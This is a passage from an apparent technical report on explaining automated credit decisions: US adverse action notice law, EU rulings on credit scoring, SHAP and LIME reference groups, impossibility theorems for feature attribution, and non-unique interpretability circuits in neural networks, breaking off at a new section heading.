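After receiving a complete application, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give its reasons in an adverse action notice or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

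The official commentary on these rules, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately what the lender actually considered or scored. A lender may not leave out a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant, so a notice may have to name the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help, according to the commentary.

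Some lenders decide in two stages, first with a score and then with a review by a loan officer. If an applicant passes the first stage but the officer rejects the application, the stated reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same facts. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then rejects the application, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic rejection, the notice must name it. A lender therefore has to know which part of its process produced the rejection, because a reason taken from the wrong stage breaks the rule even if it is true of the applicant.

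The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relies on a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four, in order of their effect on the score. These factors can differ from the reasons for the lender's decision. Suppose late payments lowered an applicant's score, but the lender rejected the application because the applicant's income was too low for the loan. Late payments are then the key factor in the score, but insufficient income is the principal reason for the rejection. According to the commentary, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the decision.

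The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) summarises the two main purposes that courts and legislators gave for the notices. Having to explain their decisions makes it harder for lenders to discriminate, and knowing the reasons helps applicants correct a mistake or improve their credit. Both purposes require the notice to give the reasons that actually decided the case.

### The benchmarks of 1982

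A scorecard gives an applicant points for every input variable, but those points do not show which variables were the principal reasons. The lender has to compare them with something. The commentary offers two ways of doing so, and the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, a blog post from 2020, dates both to 1982. In either case, the lender computes for each variable $j$

$$\text{shortfall}_j = \text{average points for } j \text{ in the comparison group} - \text{applicant's points for } j$$

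and reports the variables with the largest shortfalls. The comparison group can be the applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can be all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. Some lenders measure the shortfall from the maximum possible points instead, as in the scorecard example earlier. FinRegLab notes an advantage of this third approach, which is that the lender need not recalculate anything when it moves the pass mark.

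Regulators addressed the choice of reference group decades before it became a technical question with SHAP. They permitted several reference groups, and the choice among them can change the ranking of an applicant's reasons.

### From proxy models to Shapley values

The formula needs points for each variable, and a boosted-tree model or neural network has none. Some companies first worked around this by fitting a linear regression, called a proxy model, to the complex model's predictions and taking the reasons from the regression. In its 2026 framework, FinRegLab reports wide agreement that proxy models cannot accurately measure how much each variable matters in the original model, and advises lenders not to use them for notices.

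In 2018 FICO, with Google and several universities, ran a public competition, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. FICO released the home-equity data that Bücker and colleagues later analysed, and asked teams to build a complex model of default and explain it. An IBM team won first prize with a short set of readable rules. A Duke University team that included Rudin also submitted a readable model, which was about as accurate as one that needed a separate explanation, and FICO gave the team a special award. The competition shows that post hoc explanation was never the only option for lenders, though it is weak evidence about lending in general because it used one small, carefully prepared table.

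In its blog post two years later, the CFPB invited lenders to help it explore whether the 1982 benchmarks could work with AI models, how accurate the new explanation methods were, and how to describe complicated reasons to consumers. It also pointed out that the rules were flexible, because lenders did not have to say how a factor counted or choose reasons from a fixed list. In a notice later placed above the post, the agency said that the post's account of the law was incomplete and that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot give accurate reasons.

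Lenders have since increasingly moved to Shapley values, according to FinRegLab. One attraction is that the method closely follows the 1982 arithmetic. A scorecard's output is a sum of points, so a variable makes the same difference regardless of the order in which variables are added. Its marginal SHAP value is therefore the applicant's points for that variable minus the reference group's average, which is the shortfall with its sign reversed. SHAP thus gives the same reasons as the commentary's method for a scorecard, and it extends the comparison to complex models, where the effects of variables depend on one another.

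By 2023, lenders were using machine-learning models to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). Lenders and regulators were still debating whether post hoc methods gave them enough information.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB took a firmer line in its 2022 circular. It said that lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for anyone to identify those reasons, and that a lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. In an endnote, the agency wrote that methods such as SHAP and LIME only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

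In a second circular, 2023-03 (published as CFPB, 2024), the CFPB rejected the idea that lenders could simply tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms, as some were tempted to do. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of future earnings. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop. The Federal Trade Commission, another consumer-protection agency, had already alleged in 2008 that the card company CompuCredit reduced customers' credit lines for shopping at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

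The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the duties the circulars interpreted, which come from the act and Regulation B. The CFPB had described its circulars as statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. Lenders did lose the plainest official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse them from these duties, and the only one of these documents to say that they must validate post hoc explanations. FinRegLab's framework, published eleven months later, still uses nearly the same words as the second circular to tell lenders to avoid reasons so broad or vague that they obscure what the model used.

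In April 2026 the CFPB finalised changes to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the agency removed liability for disparate impact, meaning neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

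The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the amending rule, keeps the duty to state reasons. It revises sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and some of the commentary, but leaves the notice requirements in section 1002.9 unchanged. In a revised comment on the special programmes, the agency reminds lenders that they must notify rejected applicants under that section. The agency also stated that the rule creates no new or revised disclosure requirements.

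Opponents are challenging the amendments in court. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a suit that two organisations filed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* mentions another in the District of Columbia. The amendments left Section 1002.9 unchanged, so the notice duty does not depend on who wins. But under the amendments, a reason in a notice that reveals a neutral rule with unequal effects no longer supports a claim under Regulation B, though it may support one under state law or, for housing, the Fair Housing Act. Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral variable as a stand-in for race or sex.

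### Europe: a right to understand the procedure

European law imposed a similar requirement through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, and it was unclear whether the lender or the agency had to provide this information.

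In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but treated the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe no explanation and the lender would not have the information to give one.

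In February 2025 the court decided what the explanation must contain. A mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

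An explanation that follows the court's suggestion answers a different question from one based on the American benchmarks. In the two-fact model from the previous section, suppose again that the lender rejects anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.12. Without the delinquency, the applicant's probability would fall from 0.40 to 0.10, and the lender would approve. With low utilization but the delinquency still present, it would fall only to 0.15, and the lender would still refuse. The court's approach would therefore single out the delinquency, although SHAP ranked utilization first when half of the reference group also had a delinquency. Both answers are correct about the model because they answer different questions.

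The EU's AI Act also classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and make its output interpretable to the lender. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU institutions agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027.

### How large banks produce the reasons

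The most detailed public account of current US practice is FinRegLab's framework of April 2026. It grew out of discussions with banks in a working group under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor. It mainly reflects large banks that build their own models. It describes what "many" or "some" lenders do without giving figures, so it is better evidence of which methods these banks consider defensible than of how common each method is.

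Banks frequently use interventional TreeSHAP for boosted trees. They tend to use Integrated Gradients for neural networks, and some lenders have begun to use Owen values for groups of similar variables. Banks choose the method, the reference group and the reason codes while developing the model, test them on sample applicants, and review the draft notices with compliance or legal staff.

The usual software draws its reference group at random from the data used to build the model. Many lenders instead use approved applicants, because the notice has to explain why this person was rejected when others were not. Some use everyone who applied. The table uses the two-fact model to show why the choice of reference group matters. Its population is the portfolio-like one from the previous section, in which most people have neither problem.

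| Reference group | Delinquency | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly approved (high utilization only) | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| All approved applicants | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| All applicants | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Delinquency is the top reason in every row. Utilization is a substantial second reason in two rows but not a reason in the third, because the people who only just passed also have high utilization and so don't differ from the applicant in that respect. The first and last groups correspond to the two benchmarks in the commentary, so a lender could defend either mentioning utilization in the notice or leaving it out.

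The next step is to turn variables into reason codes, the standard phrases on the notice. FinRegLab's example is an applicant with the following contributions:

| Input variable | Contribution | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.20 | Too many recent card delinquencies |
| Retail-card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.20 | Too many recent card delinquencies |
| Bank-card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 | Too many recent card delinquencies |
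| Retail-card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 | Too many recent card delinquencies |
| Card utilization today | 0.10 | Credit utilization too high |
| Average utilization, last six months | 0.10 | Credit utilization too high |
| Total unsecured credit | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies, last five years | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcies |

A notice with the top four variables would list delinquencies four times. If the lender first adds up the contributions under each reason code, delinquencies become one reason with 0.7, followed by utilization with 0.2 and unsecured balances and bankruptcies with 0.1 each, so the applicant learns about all four problems. The lender can add Shapley values because they are shares of a single total, which may not be true of the values other methods produce.

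The result still depends on how the lender groups the variables. If it separates bank cards from retail cards, delinquencies become two reasons of 0.35 each. Utilization comes third, and unsecured balances and bankruptcies tie for fourth, so a four-reason notice omits one of them. Separating delinquencies in the last 30 days from those in the last 90 has the same effect, with reasons of 0.4 and 0.3. FinRegLab finds that lenders disagree about how much detail the law requires and how much applicants can use. It warns against grouping variables just because they are correlated.

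The result also depends on when the variables are grouped. Most lenders seem to compute a value for every variable first and then add up the values in each group. In the earlier example, where utilization is split into two monthly variables, this procedure makes utilization the top reason, whereas Owen values put delinquency first.

A lender can name the right variable in a notice and still be wrong about whether it was too high or too low. In some models, predicted risk is lowest for borrowers who use a moderate share of their credit and rises with both very low and very high use. "Credit usage too high" would then be wrong for an applicant whose score fell because they used too little. The law does not require the notice to give a direction, but a lender that gives one has to get it right. Lenders sometimes change the model itself to meet their duty to explain decisions. Some constrain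 it so that predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a given variable increases, which can make predictions worse if the real pattern is U-shaped. Others avoid ratios such as debt to income so that they can report debt and income separately.

### A standard for wrong explanations

The notice duty required lenders to explain why they refused a particular applicant. Under this duty, a notice fails if it names something the model did not score, omits a principal reason, takes its reasons from the wrong stage of the decision, or is too vague for the applicant to recognise an error. A lender can check some of this against the model, for instance by replacing the values behind a reason and rescoring the applicant. The widespread rejection of proxy models is based on the same standard.

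The legal purpose of these explanations ruled out many bad ones but did not determine a single right one. The law sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, and its benchmarks can yield different reasons for the same applicant. Under the commentary, a lender can also give "age of automobile" as a reason without saying how the car's age affected the score.

This standard applies to frontier models only when someone uses them for a decision that already carries a duty to explain. Regulation B makes no exception for any technology, so a lender that let a language model reject applicants would have to give them the same specific and accurate reasons. No comparable duty covers most of what these models do. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require developers to document them and, for the most capable, to assess and reduce serious risks. Those rules do not require a reason for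 any particular output or define when an account of a model's internal workings is wrong.

Researchers therefore have to set the purpose themselves. Sharkey and colleagues list several aims, and whether an explanation fails depends on which aim it serves. An explanation meant for monitoring fails if it misses dangerous reasoning. One meant for prediction fails if the model behaves differently than predicted in a new situation, and one meant to guide a change fails if the change has unintended effects. The circuit for "Austin" passed a test of the last kind in the Texas-for-California swap, but this does not show that it would pass a test for monitoring or prediction.

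## Theorems: what an attribution cannot guarantee

The law allows the same rejection to be explained by comparison with any of several reference groups, and Shapley's uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen how to treat missing information. Researchers have since proved that some of these choices have specific drawbacks, and that there are questions attributions cannot be used to answer. Whether each proof applies to a given credit model, or is relevant to the internals of a language model, depends on its assumptions.

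### Credit for a variable the model ignores

Suppose a lender's model predicts default from recent delinquency alone:

$$p = 0.05 + 0.30D$$

The application also records high utilization ($U$), which the model ignores. Among this lender's applicants, $U$ always equals $D$, and half have both problems. The model assigns a probability of 0.35 to an applicant with both. The average is 0.20, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.15 among the features.

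In the marginal version, which fills in missing variables from the whole reference group, learning $U$ leaves the expected prediction at 0.20, so utilization receives 0 and delinquency receives 0.15. The conditional version fills them in using only people who share the known values. Everyone with high utilization also has a delinquency, so learning either fact raises the expected prediction to 0.35. Whichever variable comes first receives the whole 0.15, and averaging over the two orders gives each 0.075.

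*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that both conventions have drawbacks. The conditional version gives credit to a variable the model never reads. The amounts also depend on which variables the analyst lists. If the file held a third copy of the same information, each copy would receive 0.05, although the model would be the same. The analyst must also estimate how all the variables depend on one another, and errors in that estimate become errors in the explanation.

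The marginal version avoids these problems, but it requires running the model on applicants who do not exist, such as one with a delinquency and low utilization. The table compares three models that give identical predictions for every real applicant.

| Model | Prediction for $D=1$, $U=0$ | Prediction for $D=0$, $U=1$ | Marginal SHAP ($D$, $U$) | Conditional SHAP ($D$, $U$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
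| Reads only delinquency | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15, 0 | 0.075, 0.075 |
| Reads only utilization | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0, 0.15 | 0.075, 0.075 |
| Erratic on an impossible case | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.30, −0.15 | 0.075, 0.075 |

For the third model, marginal SHAP attributes a 15-percentage-point decrease in the applicant's risk to high utilization. This result comes entirely from a prediction for a kind of person who was absent from the training data. Conditional SHAP is unaffected by such predictions, but it gives the same attributions for all three models.

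The marginal version suits notices, which must name what the model scored. An investigator who suspects that a permitted variable is standing in for a forbidden one may prefer the conditional version, because it picks up indirect influence. Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposed fix that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the lender believes that missed payments cause high utilization, delinquency receives the full 0.15 even under the conditional convention, whereas the opposite belief gives it to utilization. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior beliefs a significant limitation.

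When variables are correlated, a ranking of them also cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified. The first two models in the table illustrate the conflict, since they are equally accurate and retraining could produce either one. A faithful ranking has to put delinquency first for one model and utilization first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A complete ranking has to put one variable ahead of the other. A lender who wants stability therefore has to accept a tie or a ranking that is wrong for some models.

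### The direction of an effect

A large positive attribution does not show that increasing the variable would increase the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x=1$ has a score of 2, and because the average score is 0, the attribution to $x$ is also 2. But 2 is the highest possible score, so any change in $x$ would reduce it.

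*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general for attributions that are complete and linear. "Complete" means that the attributions add up to the whole gap, which is the efficiency property under another name. "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

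The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the variable can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and some of the reference group lie outside this range. Second, the class of possible models includes models that follow any pattern of interest near the applicant and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

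Now take any two patterns near the applicant, such as "risk rises with utilization" and "risk falls with utilization". Someone sees only the attribution and has to say which pattern the model follows. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer when the first pattern is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when the second is true. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

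A coin toss achieves a total of exactly 1.

The proof adjusts the model at inputs far from the applicant's. Suppose utilization is the only input variable, the applicant uses 50 percent of the available credit, and the reference group is split evenly between people who use 10 percent and people who use 90 percent. A complete attribution must then equal the prediction for the applicant minus the average prediction for the reference group.

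| Model | Applicant's prediction | Average for reference group | Attribution | Effect of slightly higher utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Risk rises |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Risk falls |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | Risk rises |

Models A and B have the same attribution but call for opposite advice. The advice for C is the same as for A, even though their attributions are opposite. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such models for any local pattern and any attribution. Strictly, their second assumption excludes boosted trees, whose predictions change in steps. But trees could represent all three models in the table, so using trees doesn't generally protect lenders from this problem.

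This is a worst-case result, and it would matter little if such models were rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a simple family of curves with one random coefficient. Under a condition on the reference group, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the true local direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and tested whether attributions could reveal the better direction in which to change a variable, or whether the output was sensitive to that variable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

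Gradients can fall outside the theorem because they do not depend on a distant reference group. For a small enough change, the slope at the applicant's own values reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to the variable. The slope may not help with a change as large as paying off half of a card balance.

### Irrelevant variables with high scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. Under this definition, a variable is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of variables whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other variables take. Otherwise it is irrelevant. A set is minimal if removing any variable from it would break the guarantee.

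One of their small examples translates easily into credit. A lender approves cardholders if their utilization is low, and approves people without a card if they have savings. It turns down an applicant with a card, high utilization and savings. The card and the high utilization guarantee this result, so savings are irrelevant. But if all eight combinations of the three facts are equally common, the Shapley values are −0.25 for having a card, −0.375 for utilization and +0.125 for savings. The positive value for savings comes from the orders where savings enter before the card, when the applicant might still have no card and savings would then decide the outcome. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley's formula goes wrong because it counts sets of variables that an explanation should exclude.

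An irrelevant variable can even have the largest score. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva describe a model that answers yes only if exactly one of its first three inputs is 0 and the fourth is 1. When all four are 1, the answer is no, and the first three inputs guarantee it. Yet the fourth has a Shapley value of 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. A yes is possible only when the fourth input is 1, and that input stops mattering only once the other three are known. The paper proves that similar models exist for any number of variables, four or more.

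The first paper counted how often the ranking places an irrelevant variable above a relevant one. Of the 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no variables, 62 percent have at least one input for which this happens. It happens in about 10 percent of all combinations of function and input. In models trained on six benchmark datasets, the share of inputs affected ranged from 3 to 59 percent.

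These results refute the idea that a high Shapley value proves a variable was needed for the decision. They are weaker evidence against the way lenders use SHAP, because Huang and Marques-Silva rank scores by size and ignore the sign, whereas a lender lists only the variables that counted against the applicant. Savings and the fourth variable in the other model would therefore not appear on the notice. Some irrelevant variables still could, since in another of their examples an irrelevant variable scores −0.042, in the direction of the decision, while the only relevant one scores −0.417. The proofs also assume that all combinations of values are equally common. If the lender in the savings example compared the applicant only with other cardholders, savings would receive exactly zero.

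### No single neighbourhood

The results so far concern Shapley values and their relatives. A more general one comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, who showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple model to the complex one. They differ in the neighbourhood where they fit it and in how they measure the error. Let $f$ be the complex model and $\mathcal{G}$ the family of simple ones, and define the distance between them as

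$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f,g,x)$$

The quantity $d$ is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem states that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. The proof follows almost directly from the definition of $d$. Every simple model has an error of at least $d$ at some point, so any neighbourhood containing that point will do.

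Any linear explanation of the earlier two-fact model, in which delinquency and utilization reinforce each other, must be wrong by at least 5 percentage points for at least one of the four kinds of applicant. The equal-weight LIME fit achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly 5 points for all four.

The theorem places no limit on explanations when $d$ is zero, which happens when the model already belongs to the simple family, as a scorecard does. Even when $d$ is larger, an explanation can still be accurate where the user needs it. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their own theorem is more restrictive, because the failure can occur right around the applicant. Han and colleagues recommend choosing the neighbourhood first and the method second. In their tests, which included FICO's home-equity data, the best method depended on the neighbourhood. Methods that switch variables off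 did best when the test also switched variables off, and gradient methods did best when the test added small amounts of noise.

### Narrower questions and direct queries

None of these theorems shows that SHAP miscalculates. SHAP divides the gap between an applicant's score and that of a chosen reference group, and completeness is a strength for that purpose. The mistake is to read the result as advice or as a fact about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 percent drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. In its simulations, the explanations often got even the direction of a variable's true effect wrong, although the true relationship was linear.

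For SHAP, the reason is that it compares each applicant with an average. In a linear model, as in a scorecard, the attribution is the coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average. If higher utilization raises risk, an applicant with below-average utilization has a negative attribution. Dividing by that distance recovers the coefficient in this case. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped but did not fully solve the problem when they had to explain a complex model fitted to the data.

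Another way around this limit is to restrict the models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be doing on other inputs. If the model could be any polynomial, its slope at one point doesn't help, because some polynomial has that slope and also matches any finite list of values at other points. If the slopes are bounded and can change only gradually, the same information does narrow the possibilities. A constraint that risk can only rise with utilization, like those some lenders already impose, excludes models like B, so the lender knows the direction of the effect without an attribution.

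The most direct remedy is to ask the model. To find out whether utilization matters near an applicant, the lender can change it and rescore the file. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tries this takes if the output cannot change faster than some known rate $L$. Suppose the user wants to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ in the output as one variable moves within a range $\delta$. Testing $n$ random points never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

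$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For a 1 percent change in output, a 5 percent change in the variable and $L=1$, five tries give a 92 percent chance. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially when variables can act together. For ten such variables, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 evaluations. This is feasible for a credit model, but the same growth rules out an exhaustive check of a prompt with hundreds of tokens.

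### What access to the weights changes

The Bilodeau theorem assumes that a person sees only an attribution. This premise fails for a researcher with a language model's weights, who can also compute slopes, run new prompts and overwrite activations. A form of the problem that Kumar and colleagues describe still arises in activation patching, which needs a replacement value for whatever it removes. The result may be a combination of activations that no text would produce. *Position* (2026), a review of the assumptions behind such experiments, found that researchers seldom state them. One assumption is that patching does not activate a dormant pathway that the model would not otherwise use. Another is that a sparse autoencoder recovers the directions the model uses rather than an arbitrary rotation of them.

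Interpretability also has a uniqueness problem. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network are identifiable under the tests that interpretability researchers use. They chose networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The first had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and it had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

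Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's main strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like each formula's intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

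A circuit from a second XOR network shows how one neuron can have two meanings. The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when only one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A researcher will conclude that the neuron detects "not both" if they set the threshold for "on" below the middle level, and "neither" if they set it above. The circuit has 24 consistent readings, and the neuron means "not both" in 12 and "neither" in the other 12.

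The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two of the formulas that fit this second network, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent and use the same neurons. But this equivalence does not account for the 85 circuits or the neuron with two meanings.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

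Later work suggests that it does not disappear. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in a language model. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the model's size that different sets of connections inevitably add up to nearly the same output. The small differences in output do not change the model's leading answer if it is ahead by a clear margin. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found multiple circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and takes the reassuring view that different circuits carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested this idea on its own set of circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

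*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families as they answered questions in plain English. Alternative circuits were more common when the model was unsure of its answer than when it was confident. The margin argument might suggest the opposite, but it concerns circuits drawn from the whole model, while this experiment searched within one group of neurons. The finding is mildly encouraging for cases like the Dallas circuit, where the model has a clear answer. However, that circuit consists of learned features, not neurons, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists the uniqueness of such circuits as an open question.

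Researchers disagree about how much uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This view is harder to accept for monitoring, because two circuits that agree on every tested prompt may disagree on an untested one that matters. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest circuit could not single out one explanation. They suggest stricter tests, which would also require researchers to justify whatever a circuit leaves out.

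For learned features, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proposes conditions under which a dictionary would be identifiable. The main one is that a feature carried forward by one layer can still be expressed in the same dictionary. The sparse autoencoder training loss given earlier has no term that enforces this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends a more modest test of whether different methods produce equivalent features, since researchers can check this without knowing the true features.

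When several explanations pass every test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) favours statistical methods that spread confidence across all of them. Researchers could then still report what these explanations have in common. For example, in all 24 readings of the XOR circuit, one of the first two neurons detects "not both" and the other detects "neither", though the readings differ on which neuron does which.

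## Repeated runs: explanations that change when the answer does not

The theorems show that several explanations can fit the same model. Researchers find out how often this affects real explanations by recomputing them and comparing the results.

The explanation for a single rejection can change for four reasons. The explainer (the program that computes the explanation) may draw a different random sample, the applicant's data may change slightly, the lender may retrain the model, or an analyst may switch to another method. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) similarly groups robustness tests by whether they change the input, the model or the explainer's settings. Only some of these changes are defects, and they need different remedies.

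### The same method, run again

LIME creates new random variations of the applicant at every call, so two calls can give different explanations even when the model has not changed. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of how stable these explanations are. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of variables that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the 95 percent confidence intervals for the same variable's coefficient overlap between runs. Both range from 0 to 100.

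Visani and colleagues tested the indices on 56,311 loan records from Italian financial institutions, using a boosted-tree model with 20 input variables. They ran LIME ten times on the model's prediction for one reliable payer, with seven variables in each explanation. With well-chosen settings, the runs agreed, and the main reasons were a good credit-bureau score and no unpaid instalments in the past year. When the neighbourhood width and regression penalty were poorly chosen, the explanations differed from run to run.

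Two runs that each picked seven of the 20 variables at random would share 2.45 of them on average, so a variables index of 35 would be no better than chance. A high coefficients index does not mean that the coefficients are close, because wide confidence intervals overlap easily.

SHAP explanations can also vary if the software draws its reference group at random. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and the applicant fixed and ran Kernel SHAP five times, each time with a new reference group of 100 people. The table shows their results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, on two public credit datasets.

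| Dataset | Applicants tested | Pairs of runs with different top variables | Applicants whose top variable changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4 percent | 8.1 percent |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9 percent | 67.7 percent |

Give Me Some Credit has only ten input variables, so the program could try every combination of known and unknown variables. The variation between runs must therefore have come from which people were drawn for the reference group. Increasing the group from 100 to 1,600 people reduced the share of run pairs with different top threes from 49 to 19 percent.

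By a standard measure of distance, the attributions from almost every pair of runs differed by no more than the paper's threshold for random variation. Their rankings still changed, probably because many attributions were nearly equal. A lender who checked only the distance between attributions would have missed the changes in ranking.

Explanations could change between runs even when the prediction was confident. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk, yet two of the five runs had no top-three variable in common. Savings, checking-account status and loan amount each reached the top three in three runs, and no variable did so more often. This applicant is an extreme case. For the typical applicant in that dataset, three variables reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

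Rejected applicants see the explanation from only one of these runs, so chance may decide which problem they try to fix. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to state the principal reasons. A lender can make the explanation repeatable by using the same reference group every time, because interventional TreeSHAP then returns the same values. But if that group is a small random sample, the reasons still depend on who was sampled.

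### Small changes in the applicant's data

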